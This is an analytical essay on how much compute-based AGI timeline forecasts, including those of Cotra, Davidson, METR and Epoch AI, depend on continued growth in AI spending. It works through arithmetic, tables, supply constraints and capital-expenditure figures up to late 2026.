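# How much AGI timeline forecasts depend on continued growth in AI investment

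## How spending enters a compute-based forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all cognitive work as well as a human professional. People forecast its arrival by surveying experts, extrapolating AI companies' revenue or AI models' test scores, or working from computing power (compute). In a compute-based forecast, the forecaster estimates how much compute it takes to build AGI, then projects how much developers will have each year. The forecast date is the year the projected supply reaches the requirement.

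Compute-based forecasts depend on spending because they project how much compute developers will have. That amount grows each year partly because chips improve and partly because developers spend more on chips, and that spending may not keep rising. Anyone who extends past compute growth into the future is therefore also forecasting investment.

Compute-based forecasting predates the current AI boom. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who reasoned from the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) instead considered the computation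 needed to train a model comparable to the brain. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, she estimated how much compute the training would need with 2020 algorithms and when a developer could afford it. That date depends on how fast algorithms improve, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much developers are willing to spend.

### The quantities and the milestones

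A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Google's 2022 language model PaLM, for example, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of hardware. FLOP per dollar is how much computation a dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because these quantities grow by multiplication.

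Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. To put it on the same scale as hardware, forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In an example from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms.

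Effective compute is a convenient simplification. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. He does not model data as a separate input. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project pointed out that effective compute also requires a measure of capability, since "the same capability" is otherwise meaningless. The group called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". The project still uses effective compute, as do most people who build these models, because no other measure combines spending, chips and algorithms in one unit.

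Forecasters also predict different milestones. Cotra forecasts transformative AI, which would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson forecasts AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project forecasts, among other things, the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts when AI will reach a time horizon of one month. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI could pass the coding milestone years before it could do a lawyer's or a manager's job, so readers can infer little about a forecaster's date for one milestone from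 a date for another.

### The formula and the rule for delays

Davidson writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product of three factors. In plain words:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Effective compute is the product of spending on compute for the training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth adds when measured in orders of magnitude. If spending and FLOP per dollar each rise tenfold over some period and algorithmic efficiency rises a hundredfold, effective compute rises by 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 orders of magnitude.

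Let *D* be the number of orders of magnitude between today's effective compute and the amount that AGI needs, and *g* the number gained each year. The wait for AGI is then *D*/*g* years. If growth drops to a lower rate *h*, the wait becomes *D*/*h* years, which is *g*/*h* times as long.

*D* has dropped out, so someone who already has a date in mind can work out how far a slowdown would move it without knowing how much compute AGI requires. That question may never be settled, and Cotra's range of possible requirements covers more than ten orders of magnitude. The rule also makes the delay proportional to the remaining wait. A slowdown that turns a two-year wait into three years would turn a ten-year wait into fifteen, so people who expect AGI soon have less reason to worry about funding than people who expect it in the 2040s.

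The rule is exact only when growth is steady before and after the change. In several of the models, AI speeds up AI research as it improves, so growth accelerates and an exact answer requires running the model. The rule is still a good enough first estimate to show where the disagreement is.

### What happens if spending stops growing

This example uses round numbers close to those in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029, and software efficiency grows 5× a year at the start of 2026. We split the annual compute growth into a doubling of spending and a 1.3× gain in FLOP per dollar. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.3 × 5 = 13× a year, or 1.11 orders of magnitude. We also assume that AGI is five years away at that pace.

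If spending stays level, chips still improve by 1.3× a year. If algorithms also keep improving at 5× a year, effective compute grows 6.5× a year, or 0.81 orders of magnitude, and the five-year wait becomes 5 × 1.11/0.81, or about seven years. The wait grows by only about two years because halving the annual multiple removes 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, while better algorithms still supply 0.7.

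A slowdown in compute growth causes a longer delay if algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use chips. Suppose algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. On a log scale, growth of 1.3× a year is a little over a quarter of growth of 2.6× a year, so algorithmic progress slows by the same factor, from 5× a year to about 1.6×. Effective compute then grows only about 2× a year, and the five-year wait becomes about eighteen years.

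| | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps doubling | ×2 | ×1.3 | ×5 | ×13 a year | 5 years |
| Spending level, algorithms improve as before | ×1 | ×1.3 | ×5 | ×6.5 a year | about 7 years |
| Spending level, algorithms slow with compute | ×1 | ×1.3 | ×1.6 | ×2 a year | about 18 years |

The same financial event delays the forecast arrival of AGI by two years or thirteen, depending on where algorithmic progress comes from. The source of that progress is the main question in working out how much AGI timelines depend on investment.

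The proportional slowdown comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *E* for the compute that goes into experiments, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where *β* and *λ* are positive constants. A larger *β* means that each further proportional gain is harder to find as algorithms get better. *A* can grow at a steady percentage rate only if experiments grow fast enough to offset that difficulty, and the steady rate works out at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Cut the growth of experimental compute by half and, in time, algorithmic progress halves too. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. The three authors call this assumption contestable, and note that it rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster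 without any more compute.

Algorithmic progress takes time to slow to its new steady rate. At recent growth rates the adjustment takes months, by their estimate, but it takes longer when compute grows slowly, and algorithms improve faster than the steady rate in the meantime. Running the equation forward from the moment spending levels off, with *β* between 0.3 and 1 (the range in the METR note), gives a wait of roughly 13 to 16 years. Eighteen years is therefore on the high side even if the equation is right, but 13 to 16 years is still about twice the seven that follow if algorithms do not need growing compute to improve.

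The speed of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, and Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. If algorithms improve at 3.5× a year instead of 5×, and the freeze doesn't affect them, the wait is a little over seven years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the wait is still eighteen years whatever its original speed, because every part of the growth shrinks by the same fraction.

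### Checking the split

Compute grows when companies spend more and when each dollar buys more performance. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, capital expenditure (capex), which covers data centres, chips and other lasting equipment, has grown 70% a year at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle since that model came out in 2023. Epoch AI separately estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* for the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter.

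The 2.6× figure is about right for the industry as a whole, but the example attributes slightly too much compute growth to spending. If FLOP per dollar rises 1.5× a year, the two waits are about 6.4 and 12 years instead of 7 and 18. The longer wait is very sensitive to that growth rate because better chips are the only remaining source of compute growth once spending is level. I would not treat 1.5× as settled, though.

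Chip buyers saw gains of about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales, so the average depends heavily on one generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a longer-run figure of about 30% a year, the 1.3× used in the example.

Spending matters more for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 their compute has grown 5× a year and their cost 3.5× a year, so cheaper computation accounts for only about 1.4× a year. Individual developers can outpace the industry because they can take a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists compute spending growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. With the training-run figures and the same 5× a year for algorithms, a spending freeze would lengthen a five-year timeline to about eight years if algorithms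 keep improving at the same rate, and to more than twenty if their progress slows along with compute growth.

### Share prices, spending and compute

An "AI crash" can mean a fall in share prices, in capital expenditure or in the compute available to developers. Only the last of these appears in a compute-based forecast. Share prices and capital expenditure affect compute loosely and after a delay.

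Share prices are the furthest removed from computing power. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported that chip stocks slumped from record highs in June 2026 while demand for AI kept growing. Over the following quarter, by Epoch AI's count, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped, which are AI chips that Google designs. A sudden fall in share prices leaves existing chips running, though a long slump could make it harder for companies to raise money for data centres.

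A fall in capital expenditure (capex) is more serious, though its effect is also delayed. Capex pays for additions to the stock of chips, so the stock keeps growing even when capex is flat. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5× a year, and spending then levels off while FLOP per dollar rises 1.5× a year. If no chips are retired, the total stock still grows about 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third. Construction adds to the delay because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Much of the compute that arrives in a given year therefore results from decisions made well before then.

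If companies stopped buying chips, the ones they already own would keep working, and Epoch AI notes that developers can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. In the example, if compute stays constant while algorithms still improve 5× a year, the wait for AGI grows from five years to eight. If algorithmic progress instead falls in proportion to compute growth, it stops when compute stops growing, and AGI doesn't arrive until companies start buying chips again.

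Estimates differ on how long the existing stock of chips would last. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that chips the company shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Nvidia benefits if buyers believe its chips last, and other estimates of a chip's useful life go as low as two years. Developers could keep most of their compute through a fairly long halt in investment if chips last six years, but would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain it if chips last two.

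## Spending in Cotra's and Davidson's models

Cotra's model uses a fixed spending schedule from 2025 onward, regardless of what AI turns out to be useful for. In Davidson's model, published three years later, spending depends on how much work AI can do.

### Cotra's spending path

The spending input in Cotra's report is willingness to spend, the most that any developer would pay for the compute of one training run. She assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, spending would grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

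When Cotra wrote her report, she guessed that the most expensive unreleased model had cost between $2 million and $8 million. She expected the cost of the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, which meant doubling every six months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar, quotes her reasons. She thought this growth was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of a company like Google, and that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that earned little.

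Cotra based her estimate of spending on a training run in 2040 on the finances of large technology companies. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and the stock market valued large technology companies at roughly ten times their cash. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, to train a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the final training run, so she put the final run at about $100 billion. To grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, spending would have to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

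The 1% cap is based on government megaprojects. By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, or roughly 0.3% and 0.9% a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8% for NASA. The cap is therefore slightly above what the United States spent at the height of Apollo, and it covers only the compute for a single run. One percent of American GDP is now about $300 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025. Cotra used the cap as her central case, but I think it is close to the most that anyone could plausibly spend.

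The model also assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Their medians run from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation in one human lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, based on the computation in all of evolution. The model assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. With Cotra's preferred weights, it gave an 8% chance that some developer could afford the necessary compute by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050.

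### Freezing Cotra's spending at $1 billion

Her inputs allow a rough estimate of how much that date depends on spending. The table uses an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 and the two-year halving time for algorithms.

| | Assumption | Growth, 2025 to 2050 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion, rising to about $510 billion | ×510 | 2.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | ×1,000 | 3.0 |
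| Algorithms | requirement halves every 2 years | ×5,800 | 3.8 |
| Effective compute | | ×3 billion | 9.5 |

Without growth in spending, chips and algorithms together add 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, supplying 9.5 orders of magnitude takes 35 years, which moves the median from 2050 to 2060. If the compute requirement halves every three years instead of every two, the median is 2062.

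This calculation replaces Cotra's wide range of requirements with a single one and lets algorithms improve forever. Cotra capped algorithmic improvement under each hypothesis at between two and five orders of magnitude over 2020 methods, and at her halving times algorithms reach those caps between about 2040 and the early 2050s. After that, only cheaper chips can make up the missing 2.7 orders of magnitude, which takes more than 22 years. The freeze then moves the median to the early 2070s. With or without the caps, the calculation assumes that a spending freeze does not slow algorithmic research.

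How fast spending doubles has little effect on the 2050 date. Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, which Cotra confirmed to her was a fair reading. At that rate, spending reaches the cap in about 2047 instead of 2042, so it is the same by 2050 either way. The cap matters more. A cap of 0.1% of GDP would cut maximum spending tenfold and, if algorithms kept improving, delay the median by three or four years.

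### The superforecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar and the institute put the median answers into the model but kept Cotra's compute requirements.

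| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Costliest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The doubling time of spending explains more of the difference between the two dates than any other input does. Extended to 2050, the superforecasters' numbers imply a training run costing about $300 million, compared with about $510 billion in Cotra's model, a gap of 3.2 orders of magnitude. Slower growth accounts for a little over half of that gap, and the lower starting point accounts for the rest.

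Many of the forecasters multiplied the current cost of a large training run by a modest factor. They noted that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that companies such as Meta and Google were cutting budgets. Some expected a shortage of text to keep language models small, or cheaper chips to offset any growth in model size. Cotra had asked what a company would pay if it believed that a transformative model was within reach. Few of the superforecasters seem to have thought that any company would soon believe this.

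The date of 2090 was not the superforecasters' own forecast. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. The survey also defined transformative AI more narrowly than Cotra does, requiring a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the comparison and now leads the AI Futures Project, objected that it left out the most important input, the compute requirement. When he kept Cotra's other numbers and changed only the requirement to one he found reasonable, the median was around 2030. A more extreme requirement could push the median arbitrarily far into the future. Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and more important, but replied that for anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement, the tournament's inputs still move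 the median by forty years.

Freezing spending causes a longer delay when transformative AI requires more compute. Cotra's trends add about 2.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute between 2025 and 2030. If transformative AI needs only that much more, freezing spending in 2025 delays it from 2030 to late 2032. If the requirement is high enough to put the median forecast at 2050, the same freeze delays it by at least a decade.

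### How the spending forecasts turned out

Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, so any comparison with actual spending in 2025 and 2026 is rough. One of the tournament's teams estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million. If the cost of the largest runs has since grown 3.5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it reached about $2.4 billion in 2025 and $8.5 billion in 2026. Cotra's path has $1 billion and $1.4 billion for those years, and the superforecasters' path has about $38 million and $41 million. Even if the extrapolated costs are ten times too high, the corrected figures would be closer in proportion to Cotra's than to the superforecasters'.

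The tournament's spending forecast soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run to date had already passed the median superforecaster's prediction for the end of 2024. The forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses the error, though Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Cotra's two-year doubling time is harder to judge. If Epoch AI's growth rate is right, spending has recently doubled about every seven months, so her path was too slow for the first years after 2025. It could still prove too fast for the 2030s.

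Cotra's large error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs and Davidson's with Epoch AI's data, using a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox. Both forecasters came fairly close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3× more efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3×. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× they expected. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. She based her estimate mostly on one paper about image classifiers, and lowered the paper's rate because she expected progress on a general task to be harder.

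That correction also makes her kind of forecast less dependent on spending. With the old inputs, algorithms supplied about a fifth of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, so the wait would have been almost five times as long if compute had stopped growing. With the measured rates, algorithms supply nearly half, and the wait would slightly more than double, provided algorithms kept improving at 3× a year without more compute.

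In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she now required less capable AI. AI that automates most AI research now seemed to her enough to bring about the remaining capabilities. She also corrected her starting value for FLOP per dollar, which had been nearly ten times too low. A fall in technology shares pushed her forecast slightly later, because it made a $1 billion training run by 2025 seem slightly less likely.

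Spending also explains why the probability in Cotra's revised forecast rises more slowly after 2040. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the chance rises by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and by one point a year over the next decade. When a reader questioned the slowdown, she answered that developers could raise spending quickly because they were starting from a low level. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, she said, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing spending at that pace.

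Cotra has since moved her dates earlier again. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she expected AI that outperforms the best human experts at any task done remotely from a computer "probably in the early 2030s". This milestone is more demanding than the one in her 2022 revision.

### Davidson's investors respond to AI

In the same 2022 revision, Cotra wrote that extending trend lines was a weakness in her treatment of spending, because profitable AI products would probably attract more investment than the trend implied, and AI could take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. She credited Davidson with the research on this point, and his model includes both effects.

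Davidson measures AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full account of his model, weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if companies could profitably put it to work within a year. To automate the task fully, they must also have enough chips to run enough copies to replace the people who do it. Automation in Davidson's model therefore requires compute both to train an AI and to run it.

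The feedback begins with a larger training run, which produces an AI that can do a larger share of tasks. That AI brings in more revenue, so investors put more money into the next run and into research on chips and software. AI also does some of that research, which makes compute cheaper and algorithms better. The extra money and the better technology both give the next run more effective compute, and the AI it produces can do still more tasks.

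In Davidson's model, investment grows at one rate until AI can do enough for investors to take notice, then at a faster rate until it reaches a ceiling, set as a share of the economy's resources. If investors take notice earlier, the spending comes sooner, but the ceiling doesn't rise.

If spending on a training run doubled every year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach Cotra's cap of 1% of American GDP in 2033, about nine years ahead of her schedule. In 2033, a developer could spend about 18 times as much on a run as her path allows. By 2050 the two paths would be equal, because both would have been at the cap for years. Investors' response therefore matters a great deal to someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s, but hardly at all to someone whose estimate of the compute required puts it in 2050, except through the research that the early money pays for.

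According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043. Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data and got 2030. Most of this 13-year shift probably comes from faster algorithmic progress, since the old inputs for it were the furthest off. But Crox changed several inputs together, so the new date does not isolate the effect of spending.

The feedback in Davidson's model makes its forecast more sensitive to spending in one respect, because a temporary shortfall can have lasting effects. In Cotra's model, lower spending in 2028 makes that year's training run smaller and has no further effect. In Davidson's, the smaller run also produces a less useful AI, which attracts less investment in 2029 and contributes less to research. The length of the delay depends on how much of the research AI is doing by then. Early on, when AI does little of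 it, a shortfall causes not much more delay than it would in Cotra's model.

### A planner in place of investors

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also links investment to compute, compute to automated tasks, and automation to economic output, but it differs in who decides how much to invest. In Davidson's model, investors follow a rule of thumb that responds to AI's current capabilities. In GATE, a forward-looking planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. A planner who foresees that AI will eventually do most work starts spending on chips long before AI earns much.

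GATE is best read as an estimate of how much investment would be worthwhile if AI can automate most work. It helps in judging whether today's spending is absurd, but it is a weaker guide to what companies will spend, because they don't know how much compute automation requires and can't capture all the benefits that the model's planner counts.

Neither Davidson's model nor GATE produces an investor panic. In Davidson's model, investment depends on the tasks AI can already do, and AI does not lose abilities, so investors never have a reason to withdraw. At worst, disappointing progress makes investment grow more slowly. In GATE's standard form, the planner knows what the investment will return. The planner has no lenders to repay and no rival whose losses might cause alarm.

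Real investors can lose confidence while AI is still improving, because they had expected it to improve faster or earn more. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in step with their capital expenditure. To study a funding crash with either model, a forecaster has to choose its size and date and enter them as assumptions.

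## Whether investment can keep growing

Spending on compute could stop growing because developers run short of money, or because suppliers cannot provide enough chips and electricity. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines the second possibility. Training compute was then growing about 4× a year, and six more years at that rate would produce a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, an increase roughly as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

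### What the supply of power and chips allows

For each constraint, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated the share one developer could obtain, and calculated the largest training run this share would support. It assumed each run would last two to nine months.

| Constraint | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
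| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that needed 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed per FLOP by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projected that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. One company might put about a quarter of that, or 8 gigawatts, into a single run.

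The central chip estimate is equivalent to 100 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024), enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The main difficulties are making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with processors.

Data is the least certain constraint. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and images and video might add as much again. Epoch AI did not count training text written by AI models, although such text could remove the limit altogether. Latency matters only for much larger runs. Models learn in sequential steps that each take a minimum time, and larger models need more steps, which limits how much training fits into nine months.

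Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. The necessary cluster would cost developers hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI did not study whether they would spend that much, but argued that it was plausible. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, it reasoned, so investors could justify spending trillions on AI that captured even a small part of that.

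### Whether revenue can justify the spending

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, called investment the largest uncertainty in the growth of training compute. If recent trends continue, the cluster for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP. That is similar to Cotra's cap on spending for a single run, but a developer uses a cluster for many runs and products, so Epoch AI expected an individual model to account for only billions of dollars of the cost.

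Epoch AI based its case for continued spending on revenue. The leading developers' revenue had been growing about 3× a year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Developers would then have evidence that each round of spending had paid off before they committed to a larger one. Epoch AI also pointed out that Nvidia's share price made sense only if investors expected its annual revenue to grow to about $200 billion.

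This argument is partly circular. Revenue will keep tripling only if models keep improving. Epoch AI thinks models improve mainly because developers use more compute, and revenue is supposed to justify spending on that compute. Growth can continue this way for years, but one disappointing generation of models would hurt both revenue and investment. Revenue also has to pay for running the models, and developers order chips and buildings long before they know what the next model will earn.

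Epoch AI listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown. It expected that if capabilities stalled, companies would cut spending on training and focus on serving existing models cheaply. The shorter version of its analysis, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says developers might stop investing because of the expense but finds little sign of this.

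So far revenue has grown faster than the 2025 trend. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026) puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI at about $100 billion. By his figures, revenue grew 3× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at 5.5× a year in the first nine months of 2026.

### Longer lead times

Compute growth could slow even if investors remain confident. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost at once and buy $1 billion of them in about half a year. A data centre with $10 billion to $30 billion of compute takes two to three years to build. For $300 billion of compute, chipmakers would need new factories, which take four to five years.

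Investors also prefer to commit in stages, because nobody knows what AI will earn. They pay for perhaps ten times as much compute, see how the products sell, and decide whether to pay for the next increase. As projects take longer, investors wait longer before each decision. In mid-2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035.

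Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 orders of magnitude, so adding one year of lead time for each would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years. A five-year delay requires growth to slow as lead times rise. If each round of investment multiplies compute by the same factor and starts only after the previous round finishes, a initial lead time of one year means the cluster arrives in about 2035. If the lead time starts at two years, which is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for a developer of OpenAI's size, the cluster arrives in about 2033, because an extra year lengthens a two-year wait by a smaller proportion.

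The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and OpenAI's compute spending is still tripling each year. Companies have also committed money before seeing results, which weakens the assumption that they invest in stages. However, companies decided in 2024 and 2025 to build much of the capacity that opened in 2026, so longer lead times could still slow growth later in the decade.

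### Todd's window of 2028 to 2032

Todd argues that the main inputs to AI progress will become scarce between about 2028 and 2032. If AI cannot do much of AI research by then, progress will slow and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will fall substantially.

Large technology companies can already afford clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028, but another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. Todd thinks developers could afford this if AI revenue also reached trillions, which would take one to three years at recent growth rates.

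Todd worries more about chips. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Once they take up nearly all of it, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. He thinks ASML's output might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5× a year instead of the recent 3× to 5×.

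Electricity supply becomes a constraint at a similar point. AI chips could use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and Todd expects the field to struggle to keep growing that fast after the early 2030s. He estimates that with scarcer compute alone, progress that would otherwise take two years would take three to five, and that it would take five to seven if the research workforce also grew more slowly.

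Suppose the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within a wide range. The chance of AGI in a given year is then proportional to the orders of magnitude gained that year. In Todd's figures, training compute grows about 4× a year and better algorithms make it go 3× further, so effective compute gains 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth falls to 1.5× while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the gain is 0.65 and the yearly chance of AGI falls by 40%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the gain is 0.32 and the chance falls by about 70%.

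Todd gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the 40% amounts to about 12 points a year. Six slower years, from 2030 through 2035, would then bring the total to about 85% if algorithms keep improving, or about 62% if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Todd's total of 70% is between the two.

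His estimate of the slowdown is therefore reasonable, but it does not imply that AGI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later, because his numbers put half the probability that remains after 2029 before 2036. A forecaster who is confident that AGI needs only slightly more compute than today's models should expect a sharper drop, because not reaching AGI by 2030 would be strong evidence against that view.

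The chip shortage may also soften the effect of a moderate fall in funding. As long as buyers want more chips than TSMC can make, a drop in spending could reduce chipmakers' profit margins before it reduces the number of chips they sell.

### Spending in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, up from plans of about $640 billion in January. They have said spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

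| | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | negative |

Much of this money goes to Nvidia. Xinhua reported in November that the company's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. That is more than half of the $200 billion in annual revenue that its share price had implied in 2025.

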